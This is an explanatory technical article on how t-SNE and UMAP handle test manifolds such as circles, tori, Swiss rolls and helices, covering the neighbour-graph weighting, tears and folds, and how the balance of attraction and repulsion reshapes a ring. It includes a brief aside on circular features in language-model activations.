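# Recovering known manifolds such as circles, tori and helices with t-SNE and UMAP

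## Known shapes, and what t-SNE and UMAP do with them

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) are algorithms that draw data with many coordinates per point as a flat scatter plot. Biologists use them to look at cells, with thousands of gene measurements for each cell, and machine-learning researchers use them to look at the internal states of neural networks. Points that are alike in the data should land near each other in the plot. It is less clear how far a reader can trust the larger shapes that appear there, such as a ring, a branch or a gap. One way to find out is to run the algorithms on data whose shape the experimenter chose: a circle, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), a helix, or a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll.

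### Four test shapes

All four are manifolds. In their survey *Manifold learning*, Meila and Zhang (2023) introduce the manifold as a generalisation of curves and surfaces that looks like ordinary flat space around every point. A short enough piece of a circle is nearly a straight line, and a small enough patch of a torus is nearly flat. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. The ambient space is the space in which the data are given, and it may have far more dimensions than the manifold.

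| Shape | Formula | Intrinsic dimension | What a faithful flat picture looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | $(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$ | 1 | a closed loop |
| Open helix | $(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ ct)$ | 1 | a curve with two ends |
| Swiss roll | $(t\cos t,\ t\sin t,\ h)$ | 2 | a rectangle |
| Torus | $((R+r\cos v)\cos u,\ (R+r\cos v)\sin u,\ r\sin v)$ | 2 | none exists |

The angles $\theta$, $u$ and $v$ each run from 0 to $2\pi$. In the helix, $c$ sets the spacing between turns. In the torus, $r$ is the radius of the tube and $R$, which is larger, is the distance from the centre of the hole to the middle of the tube. For the Swiss roll, *Manifold Fitting in Ambient Space* (2019) uses $t$ from $3\pi/2$ to $9\pi/2$ and $h$ from 0 to 11, which gives a sheet with one and a half turns.

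The Swiss roll is a useful test because points that are close in space can be far apart along the sheet. A point on the inner edge, at $t = 3\pi/2$, and the point one full turn further out at the same height are $2\pi$ (about 6.3) apart in a straight line, but about 50 apart along the sheet. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) makes the same point about manifolds in general. Only short straight-line distances are therefore safe to use.

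Meila and Zhang note that a single flat chart covers the Swiss roll, while a sphere or a torus needs at least two. No algorithm can flatten a torus into two dimensions intact, so the interesting question is where the damage occurs. For this reason, *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) also tries UMAP with three, five and ten output dimensions.

These shapes can also be placed in spaces with more than three dimensions. For example, if $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors in a 768-dimensional space, the points $m + a\cos\theta\, e_1 + a\sin\theta\, e_2$ form a circle of radius $a$ around the point $m$, and the angle $\theta$ still determines each point's position. Although noise in the extra dimensions can do harm, empty ones do not. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux placed a five-dimensional sphere in ambient spaces of 6 to 50 dimensions, and the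 estimates of its intrinsic dimension did not change. They explain that a typical estimator uses only the distances between points, which this kind of placement preserves.

### Why a known shape is a fair test

With real data there is often nothing to check a plot against, because the plot is anyone's first view of the data. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) defend such plots as a kind of microscope, but concede that a visual impression can mislead and then be hard to dismiss. Sampling points from a shape with a known formula avoids this problem. With a circle, for example, we know in advance which points are neighbours, how many pieces there are and whether the curve closes. Colouring each point by its angle then makes most errors easy to see.

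A test dataset can also have no curve or surface to recover. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, the paper that introduced the method, spread points evenly through a solid cube and coloured each by its position. When they set UMAP to use few neighbours per point, the plots showed structure anyway, which they attributed to random sampling noise.

Knowing the true shape also lets researchers measure a method's error instead of judging its output by eye. Candanedo and Patiño (2026), in *Diffusion Maps is not Dimensionality Reduction*, sampled points from a flat sheet 60 units long and 10 high, rolled it up without stretching it, and gave the rolled version to UMAP and two older methods, Isomap and diffusion maps. They then fitted the linear map, plus a shift, that best carried each method's output back onto the original sheet, and measured the remaining error. Isomap came close to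 the original with very few output coordinates. UMAP recovered much of the sheet with few coordinates and kept improving as it was given more. Diffusion maps needed many coordinates before their error fell below that of the other two.

The fitting step in this test has access to the right answer, which no user of UMAP has, so the test is generous in that respect. But it is also strict, because it counts uneven stretching as error even where the sheet is still in one piece. You therefore can't tell from a middling score whether UMAP cut the sheet or only bent it, and making that distinction requires names for the different errors.

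*Rehabilitating Isomap* (2020) remarks that Swiss rolls "have played an outsized role" in the field's short history, ever since the original Isomap paper used 1,000 points on one. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) complained that seven earlier techniques did well on artificial data but often poorly on real, high-dimensional data. Their complaint is a good reason to discount a method's success on artificial data, but a much weaker reason to discount its failure. If a method cuts a smooth, densely sampled, noiseless sheet, there is little reason to expect it to keep a rougher one whole.

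### Tear, fold and merge

The layout is the set of positions that t-SNE or UMAP gives the points in the picture. Most papers call this an "embedding", but in geometry an embedding is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, and the tests check whether the layout fits that description.

Twelve points lie on a ring, labelled 1 to 12 as on a clock face. Each point has two neighbours, and 12 is next to 1.

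In a **tear**, points that are close together on the manifold end up far apart in the layout. Suppose the layout puts the twelve points of the ring along a straight line in order from 1 to 12. Eleven of the twelve neighbouring pairs are still side by side, but points 12 and 1 are now at opposite ends. A viewer who did not know about the ring would see a line.

A **fold** keeps the layout continuous but lays distant parts of one manifold on top of each other. Squashing the clock face sideways into a vertical line puts 1 on 11, 2 on 10, 3 on 9, 4 on 8 and 5 on 7. Neighbouring numbers are still close, so there is no tear, but 3 and 9 now share a spot even though they were on opposite sides of the ring.

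A **merge** occurs when parts that are separate in the data become one piece in the layout. For example, if the odd numbers on a clock face form one ring of six points and the even numbers form another ring well above it, a layout that ignores height shows a single ring of twelve points in clock order.

"Fold" and "merge" can describe the same picture. A helix seen from the end looks like a circle. The curve has folded onto itself, and its turns, which had gaps between them, have merged. "Merge" is the better word when a gap has been lost. With finitely many points, these distinctions are also a matter of degree. A tear is only a distance between neighbours that is many times larger than the others, and a badly stretched part of the curve can look much the same.

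A tear can be legitimate, as in every flat map of the globe. *LDLE* (2021) presents a method that tears closed surfaces on purpose and colours the two sides of the cut to show which edges belong together. Standard t-SNE and UMAP plots lack these marks, so the reader can't tell a cut from a real edge.

### Two stages, and one projection

t-SNE and UMAP share a plan. McInnes and colleagues divide it into two stages, and they put t-SNE in the same family even though its own literature does not usually describe it this way.

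Both algorithms first build a neighbour graph, linking each data point to its nearest neighbours in the ambient space and giving closer neighbours more weight. Perplexity in t-SNE and n_neighbors in UMAP control how many neighbours count. The algorithms then place every point in the plane and gradually move the points to improve the fit between nearness in the plane and the graph weights. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to a system of springs that pull two points together if they are too far apart for their similarity and push them apart if they are too close. The fit is never perfect. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (Calder, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the plane has too little room for all the distances, so these methods preserve the short ones rather than the long ones.

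On the clock face with two neighbours per point, the graph has twelve links, 1–2, 2–3 and so on round to 12–1. These links form the whole ring but don't record its size. The step that moves the points uses only these links and the starting positions.

A layout can go wrong in two ways. First, the graph may contain false links. If 5,000 points evenly cover the Swiss roll above, a point away from the edges has roughly 600 others within 6.3 units on its own turn of the sheet, so a graph with fifteen neighbours per point never links it to the next turn. With only 100 points, there are about twelve within that distance, and the same setting starts to link one turn to another. The layout then pulls together parts of the sheet that are far apart along it. Second, the graph may be right but the points may settle into a poor arrangement. De Bodt and colleagues point out that the optimisation has many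 local optima, and that different starting positions can produce different pictures.

Principal component analysis (PCA) has neither stage. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and projects every point perpendicularly onto the plane of those two directions. This projection is a fixed linear map, so anyone can apply it to new points later. Standard t-SNE and UMAP learn a position for each point but no explicit formula for getting from the data to the plane, so adding a new point to a finished layout is less straightforward.

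PCA is a projection, so it never makes a distance longer and cannot move neighbours further apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton's claim that keeping very similar points close together is "typically not possible with a linear mapping" is therefore hard to accept as stated. But a projection can also place distant points next to close ones, which folds the shape or merges parts of it. A view along the axis of the Swiss roll shows the spiral but puts points at different heights on top of each other, and a view from the side makes the turns overlap. A clean circle lies in a plane, so PCA returns it whole as long as nothing else in the data varies more.

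t-SNE and UMAP can tear as well. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) argues that people who read these plots as pictures of a manifold are assuming a continuous map, and that the assumption is false: the analysis there found points of discontinuity, with severe distortion as the result. A plain case appears in *Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors* (2026), where standard UMAP broke a connected Swiss roll into several pieces.

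t-SNE and UMAP go back to *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding* (Hinton and Roweis, 2002), which aimed to place objects in a few dimensions so that each kept its neighbours. In 2008, van der Maaten and Hinton's t-SNE made the optimisation easier and reduced the crowding of points in the middle of the plot. UMAP followed in 2018 with a theoretical basis in geometry and topology, though de Bodt and colleagues trace its algorithm to a faster variant of t-SNE.

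### Why this matters for language models

A language model turns each piece of text into activations, vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and some researchers think that certain concepts form curves among these vectors. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reported that activations for the seven weekdays lie in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. One way they screened candidates was to look through PCA plots for shapes such as circles. Whether a circle is visible depends on which directions are plotted. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, varied both the hour and the day in their prompts to Llama-3.1-8B. The direction of greatest variation followed the clock time, and the weekday circle lay in the second and third directions, so a plot of the first two would have shown it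 edge-on. They also concluded that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle, with little meaningful between them. If they are right, a faithful plot would show seven clumps, so seeing separate clumps would not mean that the plotting method had broken up a continuous ring.

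## How each method decides which points are neighbours

t-SNE and UMAP use different formulas to weight the links of the neighbour graph, but in both the user chooses a number of neighbours, not a distance, and each point gets its own distance scale. Much of what happens to a ring at this stage follows from that choice.

### t-SNE: a bell curve around each point

t-SNE centres a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, on each data point $i$ and gives every other point $j$ a share of the weight:

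$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance between points $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_i$, the bandwidth, is the width of the bell curve. For each point $i$, the shares $p_{j|i}$ add up to 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe $p_{j|i}$ as the probability that point $i$ would pick point $j$ as its neighbour.

The user never sets $\sigma_i$ directly. Instead, the user sets the perplexity, which is 2 raised to the entropy of the shares:

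$$\text{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

If a point divides its weight equally among 30 others, its perplexity is 30. If the weights are unequal, more than 30 points must share them to reach the same value. Perplexity rises with the bandwidth $\sigma_i$, so the algorithm can find the right bandwidth for each point by binary search. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values.

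With $n$ points, the perplexity cannot exceed $n-1$. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) treats any setting at or above that value as an infinite bandwidth, which gives all the other points equal weight. On the twelve-point clock face with a perplexity of 11, points 1 and 6 would therefore have the same weight as neighbours of 12, and the weights would contain no information about the ring.

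The shares need not agree in the two directions, because $i$ and $j$ have different bandwidths. t-SNE averages them:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

This protects outliers. An outlier gets almost no weight from other points, but its own weights for them still add up to 1, so its links always total at least $1/2n$. Van der Maaten and Hinton explain that without this minimum, an outlier's position in the layout would hardly affect the cost function.

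### What perplexity 30 means on a circle

Take 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle. They are 0.36 degrees apart, and over a short arc the straight-line distance is practically the same as the distance along the curve. Measure $\sigma$ in units of this spacing. The weights around a point are then the heights of a bell curve at the whole numbers, and if the curve is more than a spacing or so wide, their entropy is close to that of a continuous Gaussian, $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. Therefore

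$$\text{Perp}\approx\sqrt{2\pi e}\;\sigma\approx 4.13\,\sigma.$$

Perplexity 30 gives a bandwidth of about 7.3 spacings, or 2.6 degrees of arc. The exact value is closer to 7.5 because t-SNE leaves the central point out of its own sum. A binary search between 1 and 10 spacings, where the perplexities are 3.5 and 40.5, tries 5.5 spacings (perplexity 22), then 7.75 (perplexity 31), and converges soon after.

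The same calculation works in more dimensions. Murray and Pickarski (2024), in *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE*, prove that for data of dimension $d$ the bandwidth approaches

$$\sigma\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi e}}\left(\frac{\text{Perp}}{\text{density}}\right)^{1/d},$$

where density is the number of points per unit of length, area or volume. On an evenly sampled surface, perplexity 30 reaches only about 1.3 spacings, since the neighbours now lie in every direction. The proof requires the perplexity to grow with the number of points, and *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) objects that results of this kind need perplexities much larger than many people use. For an evenly spaced curve the objection has little force, because one can simply add up the weights. For random samples at ordinary settings the formula is only a guide, and the bandwidth will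 vary from point to point.

### UMAP: a fixed list of neighbours

UMAP first finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point and ignores everything else. It then takes the distance to the nearest one, $\rho_i$, and subtracts it from all the others. The weight from $i$ to a listed neighbour $j$ is

$$v_{j|i}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\;d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),\qquad \sum_j v_{j|i}=\log_2 k.$$

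The second equation fixes $\sigma_i$, again by a search. McInnes and colleagues chose the total $\log_2 k$ from experiments, not theory. Subtracting $\rho_i$ gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1, so every point has at least one strong link. *How UMAP Works*, the guide that accompanies the umap-learn software, explains that this matters most in high-dimensional data, where even the nearest neighbour may be far away.

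To combine the two directions, UMAP uses a "fuzzy union":

$$v_{ij}=v_{j|i}+v_{i|j}-v_{j|i}\,v_{i|j}$$

If the two weights were the probabilities of two independent links, their union would be the probability that at least one link exists. The union gives one-sided links more weight than t-SNE's average does. When the weight from $i$ to $j$ is 0.8 and $i$ is not among $j$'s listed neighbours, the union is 0.8, while an average would be 0.4.

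UMAP's default is $k=15$, according to umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide*. This gives each point fourteen neighbours besides itself, because McInnes's *Source code for umap.umap_* counts each point as the first entry in its own list. On the evenly spaced circle, each point is linked to the seven points on either side, which span 2.5 degrees in each direction. The scale $\sigma_i$ works out to about 1.4 spacings, so the weights roughly halve with each further step.

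| Distance along the circle, in spacings | UMAP weight, $k=15$, after the union | t-SNE weight, perplexity 30, relative to the adjacent point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.0003 |

t-SNE at perplexity 30 thus spreads its weight over a much longer arc than UMAP at its default. The numbers themselves are not comparable either. If one computes the perplexity of the UMAP weights in the table, it comes to about 9, not 15.

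t-SNE's weights never quite reach zero in the formula, but fast implementations cut them off. Melville, a co-author of the UMAP paper, notes that the widely used Barnes-Hut version of t-SNE keeps three times as many neighbours as the perplexity. For perplexity 30 that is 90 points, or 45 on each side of the circle, and the weights it drops there are negligible.

The exact weights may matter little in UMAP. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, analysed the optimisation and concluded that it uses little beyond the list of which points are linked. When they inverted the nonzero weights on data from cells of the worm *C. elegans*, the picture was much the same, "if not better". A false link with a small weight may therefore do more harm in UMAP than the weight suggests.

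### Gaps in a random sample

Real data are rarely evenly spaced. If the 1,000 points fall on the circle at random, random sampling alone makes the gaps between them vary a great deal. *Monotonicity, asymptotic normality and vertex degrees in random graphs* shows that about $ne^{-a}$ of the $n$ gaps are more than $a$ times the average. For 1,000 points, that is about 50 gaps over three times the average and 7 over five times. The largest gap should be about 7.5 times the average, or 2.7 degrees, by a formula that Schlemm (2014) quotes in *Limiting distribution of the maximal distance between random points on a circle*. The smallest is about a thousandth of the average.

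A large gap can break the neighbour graph. Suppose each point links to its $m$ nearest others. The points at the two edges of a gap will link only to their own sides if the gap is longer than the next $m$ gaps put together, on the left and also on the right. Points further back have even less reason to reach across. Treating the gaps as independent, one can work out how many breaks to expect among 1,000 random points:

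| n_neighbors in UMAP | Other points linked, $m$ | Expected gaps with no link across |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 333 |
| 3 | 2 | 130 |
| 5 | 4 | 22 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 14 | 0.004 |

With evenly spaced points, n_neighbors = 3 would give a complete ring. With random points it leaves about 130 separate pieces, and even n_neighbors = 10 leaves a break in roughly one sample in four. A single break leaves the graph connected, but as a chain with two ends instead of a ring. In either case the gap is there before the layout begins, and the layout has no link across it to pull its edges together. McInnes and colleagues warn that small values tend to break a manifold into many components, and the table shows that on a clean curve this risk falls quickly as n_neighbors increases.

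t-SNE has no such sharp threshold, but a small perplexity has nearly the same effect. At perplexity 2, a point on the edge of the largest gap needs a bandwidth of only about one average spacing, and the weight it gives to a point across the gap is less than a ten-millionth of what it gives to its nearest neighbour. At perplexity 30 the bandwidth is about as wide as the gap, and the link across it keeps more than half the weight of the shortest links.

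*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Distill, 2016) tests t-SNE on a closed curve tied in a knot. Of five runs at perplexity 2, two ended as a circle and three had artificial breaks, while five runs at perplexity 50 looked identical apart from rotation and reflection. All five runs at perplexity 2 used the same data and therefore the same weights, so the weights alone cannot explain why their results differed. More likely, weights this local keep the loop intact but constrain it too weakly for the optimisation to recover it every time.

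### Links across a narrow waist

Raising the number of neighbours can create false links, as having too few points did on the Swiss roll. Suppose the ring is squeezed into an hourglass whose two sides run parallel at the waist, five spacings apart. A point directly across the waist then gets the same weight as one five spacings along the curve, even if the route to it along the curve is hundreds of spacings long.

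With n_neighbors = 5, UMAP links each point at the waist only to the two nearest points on each side, which preserves the outline. With 15, four of the fourteen links cross the waist, though they carry only about 5% of the weight. For t-SNE, the share of the weight that crosses is about 0.2% at perplexity 5 and about a third at perplexity 30. A graph with such crossing links is closer to a figure of eight than to a simple ring, and a layout faithful to it would pinch the two sides together. False links can form between the turns of a tightly wound helix in the same way.

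So a setting has to be large enough to bridge the random gaps and small enough not to bridge the waist. More data makes this easier, because the gaps shrink while the waist stays the same width. If the waist is narrower than the larger gaps, there may be no setting that does both.

### A ring with more points on one side

Linking all points within a fixed distance works poorly when sampling is uneven, though it avoids having to choose a number of neighbours. Suppose 900 points are spaced evenly on one half of a circle and 100 on the other, so that adjacent points are 0.2 degrees apart on the dense half and 1.8 degrees apart on the sparse half. A fixed radius of 1.5 degrees would link each dense point to fourteen others and leave almost every sparse point with none.

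UMAP avoids this by treating the data as if they were evenly spread. According to umap-learn, the method treats apparent differences in density as differences in the notion of distance across the manifold. In effect, it scales distances from each point according to how far away that point's nearest neighbours are. Away from the two places where the halves join, every point on the uneven ring has seven neighbours on each side, at distances of one to seven times the local spacing, and $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ grow in proportion to that spacing. The weights on both the dense and sparse halves are therefore identical to those on the evenly sampled circle.

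This has the advantage of keeping the sparse half in one piece, but the graph contains almost no record of where the sampling was dense. If the layout then gives equally weighted links equal lengths, the dense half of the circle takes up 900 of 1,000 steps, or 324 degrees of the drawn ring, and the sparse half gets the remaining 36 degrees. Most angles read from the plot would be badly wrong, although the points would be in the right order.

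t-SNE does much the same, because a fixed perplexity also gives sparse regions a wider bandwidth. On this ring, perplexity 30 corresponds to about 1.5 degrees on the dense half and 13 on the sparse half. Distill drew two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE showed them at about the same size. Damrich and Hamprecht cite a similar finding for UMAP, in which dense regions spread out and sparse ones contract.

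### What is left of the shape

The evenly sampled circle has 499,500 pairs of points, and UMAP's graph at the default setting links 7,000 of them, or 1.4%. These links preserve the order of the points and the fact that the curve is closed, so following them in one direction leads back to the start.

The graph does not record distances between remote points, beyond what one could reconstruct by adding up short steps. The shortest route between opposite points takes 72 links, and nothing in the graph shows that they are one diameter apart. The overall size is also lost, as on the clock face, because doubling the radius doubles $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ and leaves every weight unchanged. The graph does not record the angles at which the curve bends either. A circle, a long oval and a loop that winds through hundreds of dimensions all produce practically the same graph if the points are evenly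 spaced, the bends are gentle and no two stretches come close together. A layout that shows any of them as a wobbly closed loop has therefore kept everything the graph contained.

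## How attraction and repulsion change the width of a ring

In the second stage, each method moves the points to reduce a loss function, a number that falls as the layout fits the neighbour graph better. Every move combines a pull between linked points with a push between points in general. The width of a ring depends largely on the balance between the two.

### t-SNE's loss

t-SNE computes similarities in the layout as well as in the data. Write $y_i$ for the position of point $i$ in the plane and $r_{ij}$ for the distance between $y_i$ and $y_j$. Then

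$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+r_{ij}^2},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{k\neq l}w_{kl}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1, as the graph weights $p_{ij}$ do. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

t-SNE penalizes drawing two close neighbours far apart much more than drawing two unrelated points close together. The first error pairs a large $p_{ij}$ with a tiny $q_{ij}$, which produces a large penalty. The second produces a small one because, as van der Maaten and Hinton explain, it only wastes some of the total similarity, which other pairs could have used.

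The gradient splits into two sums:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_j p_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)\;-\;4\sum_j q_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)$$

The algorithm steps against the gradient, so the first sum pulls point $i$ towards its neighbours and the second pushes it away from every other point. The second sum contains no graph weights, and it is the slow part because it runs over all pairs. The fast version in *Barnes-Hut-SNE* (2013) treats each distant group of points as a single point, so it still approximates the repulsion from every point.

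The formula for $w_{ij}$ has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly with distance. A bell curve $\exp(-r^2)$ drops to 1% of its peak at a distance of 2.1, while $w_{ij}$ drops to 1% at 9.9. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it to address what they call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane at most three can. Points at a moderate distance in the data therefore have to be placed much further out in the layout. With a bell curve in the layout, many small attractions would pull them back to the centre. The heavy tail lets them stay far out with little increase in the loss.

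A flat ring has no crowding problem, but t-SNE applies the same formula to it. Van der Maaten and Hinton also note that, in t-SNE's predecessor, an exact copy of the data is not a perfect fit even when the layout has as many dimensions as the data, because the bandwidth varies from point to point in the data but is fixed in the layout. The same is true of t-SNE, so it shouldn't be expected to return a flat ring unchanged.

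### UMAP's stated loss, and the shortcut

UMAP does not divide by a total. Its layout similarity is $w_{ij}=1/(1+a\,r_{ij}^{2b})$, with $a\approx1.58$ and $b\approx0.89$ by default, and McInnes and colleagues set out to minimise the cross-entropy between these similarities and the graph weights $v_{ij}$. Apart from terms that do not depend on the layout, this is

$$L=-\sum_{i\neq j}\Big[v_{ij}\ln w_{ij}+(1-v_{ij})\ln(1-w_{ij})\Big].$$

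The first term attracts and the second repels. Each pair's contribution is lowest when $w_{ij}=v_{ij}$, so a layout that reproduced every graph weight would minimize the total. Almost all pairs have no link, so their repulsive weight $1-v_{ij}$ is 1.

Adding up the repulsion among a million points would involve about 500 billion pairs, so UMAP uses negative sampling. It goes through the links, using strong ones more often than weak ones. Each time it uses the link from $i$ to $j$, it pulls the two points together, then draws $m$ points at random from the whole dataset ($m=5$ by default) and pushes $i$ away from each. This saves time but also changes the loss.

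### A ring that starts in the right place

Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on data that needed no reduction. They drew 1,000 points uniformly from a ring-shaped band in the plane, set UMAP to produce two dimensions, and used the original points as the starting layout. After 10,000 epochs (rounds of updates), far more than usual, the circular shape was still visible, but the band had collapsed almost to a line. The result was much the same with the default starting layout and the default number of epochs. In a similar test on a filled square, the points gathered into clumps.

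They then computed the stated loss for three layouts of the ring, averaging over seven runs. In the first layout, the points are so far apart that every similarity between them is zero.

| Graph weights used in the loss | Completely scattered points | UMAP's result | Original ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP's usual weights | 62,959 | 70,235 | 136,329 |
| Weights computed from the ring with the layout formula | 902,757 | 331,666 | 224,584 |

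In the first row, a layout of scattered points with no ring has a lower loss than UMAP's own result. Its loss comes only from linked points that are far apart, whereas the original ring's loss comes from the many unlinked points that lie close together.

The scattered score would be finite even without the 0.0001 that Damrich and Hamprecht add inside the logarithms. A rough calculation without it, using the same total link weight and points placed at random over a disc of radius 30, gives a loss of about 55,000.

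UMAP normally measures similarity differently in the data and in the layout. The second row uses the same formula for both, which also rules out that difference as an explanation and makes the original ring the best possible layout. UMAP started from that ring but moved to a layout with a loss almost 50% higher. This time the band grew wider and developed spurious curves.

### Where the repulsion went

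Damrich and Hamprecht explain both results by counting pulls and pushes. Let $d_i=\sum_j v_{ij}$ be the total weight of point $i$'s links.

The software stores every link in both directions, so in an average epoch the pair $i,j$ receives $2v_{ij}$ pulls. Point $i$ sets off $d_i$ rounds of random draws per epoch, with $m$ draws in each, and any particular point $j$ has a chance of $1/n$ of coming up in each draw. That makes $d_i m/n$ pushes on $i$ away from $j$. Counting the pushes on $j$ away from $i$ in the same way gives $d_j m/n$. The loss that matches these counts is

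$$\tilde L=-\sum_{i\neq j}\Big[v_{ij}\ln w_{ij}+\frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n}\ln(1-w_{ij})\Big].$$

The attraction is as stated, but the repulsive weight has dropped from $1-v_{ij}$ to $(d_i+d_j)m/2n$.

The ring has $n=1{,}000$ points, and the settings are $k=15$ and $m=5$. Damrich and Hamprecht find that $d_i$ is usually close to its minimum, $\log_2 15\approx3.9$. The repulsive weight is then $7.8\times5/2{,}000\approx0.02$, a fiftieth of the stated weight for an unlinked pair. With 100,000 points and the same settings, it would be 0.0002.

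When UMAP pushes point $i$ away from a randomly drawn point, it moves only $i$. This halves the push that $i$ receives, to a weight of about 0.01. Damrich and Hamprecht show that this one-sided rule does not in general follow the gradient of any loss function. To get a proper loss, they changed the push to move both points and embedded the ring again. The result was similarly over-contracted but slightly rounder.

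The best similarity for a linked pair also changes. Under the effective loss it is

$$w_{ij}^*=\frac{v_{ij}}{v_{ij}+(d_i+d_j)m/2n},$$

which is close to 1 for any link of moderate weight. The evenly spaced circle of 1,000 points shows what this means for distances. There $d_i$ is about 5.2, so the repulsive weight is 0.026. Solving for the layout distance at which each pair would ideally sit gives:

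| Distance along the circle, in spacings | Graph weight | Ideal layout distance, stated loss | Ideal layout distance, effective loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 5.7 | 0.74 |

No layout can meet all these distances at once, but under the effective loss even the weakest link pulls its two points toward a distance of one unit or less.

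Many links run across a band as well as along it, and all of them contract. The hole probably survives because unlinked points repel each other. Shrinking the whole loop would bring each point closer to hundreds of others, and their combined repulsion resists the shrinking. Thinning the band hardly changes the distance to the far side of the loop, so it meets little resistance.

The same formula also explains the band that grew wider, which is good reason to trust it. With weights computed from the layout formula, $d_i$ averaged about 100, which raises the repulsive weight to 0.5. The ideal similarity is then lower than the graph weight for pairs whose weight is above 0.5, and higher for pairs whose weight is below 0.5. Near neighbours should therefore move apart and distant points should move closer together, as they did.

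The same holds for real data from *C. elegans* cells, where the stated repulsive weight averaged 0.9999 but the largest effective weight was 0.0043. The stated loss rose during much of the run while the effective loss fell. The seam cells spread clearly across two dimensions in a PCA plot but form nearly a line in the UMAP plot.

### The attraction–repulsion spectrum

t-SNE and UMAP differ less in the kind of forces they use than in the balance between them. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, multiplied all of t-SNE's attractive forces by a factor $\rho$, called the exaggeration, and compared the results with other methods. Many t-SNE programs already use $\rho=12$ for the first 250 steps, to help similar points find each other, and then return to 1. Böhm and colleagues left it on.

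| Exaggeration $\rho$ in t-SNE | Method with similar layouts |
|---|---|
| 1 | standard t-SNE |
| about 4 | UMAP |
| about 30 | ForceAtlas2, a program for drawing networks |
| towards infinity | Laplacian eigenmaps |

The positions are approximate. By a correlation between layout distances, the best match for UMAP was between 4 and 15 on most datasets.

Böhm and colleagues also checked that UMAP's layouts result from its weak repulsion and not from random sampling. They wrote a version that computes all the repulsion and multiplies it by an adjustable factor. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, a factor of 0.0001 gave a picture like ordinary UMAP's. Damrich and Hamprecht predict a factor of 0.00014 from their counting. At a factor of 1, which corresponds to the published loss, repulsion dominated the picture.

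To test how the balance affects a continuous shape, Böhm and colleagues built a chain of 20 round clouds in 50 dimensions, with 1,000 points in each and few links from one cloud to the next. From a random start, $\rho=30$ recovered the chain almost as well as Laplacian eigenmaps did, while $\rho=2$ recovered only stretches of it. Standard t-SNE showed 20 separate clusters and lost their order. These runs left out early exaggeration, which made them a harsher test than normal use. On MNIST, however, stronger attraction preserved fewer near neighbours. The share of each point's 15 nearest neighbours that were still among its nearest in the layout fell from 34% at $\rho=1$ to 12% at $\rho=4$ and 6% at $\rho=30$.

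For a ring, we can calculate the layout at the far end of the spectrum, which is given by Laplacian eigenmaps. This method uses as coordinates the functions that change most slowly between linked points, under a constraint that stops everything shrinking to a single point. On a ring, these functions are essentially the cosine and sine of the angle, and they hardly depend on the distance from the centre. For a densely and evenly sampled ring with an inner radius of 0.8 and an outer radius of 1, they give a circle whose width is about 0.2% of its radius, compared with 20% of the outer radius in the original. Exaggeration therefore makes a ring rounder and helps to hold it together, but it also erases the ring's width.

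*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) goes further and equates UMAP with the spectral methods at this end. But its exact result uses a bell curve in place of UMAP's heavy-tailed similarity, and a position near $\rho=4$ is still far from the limit.

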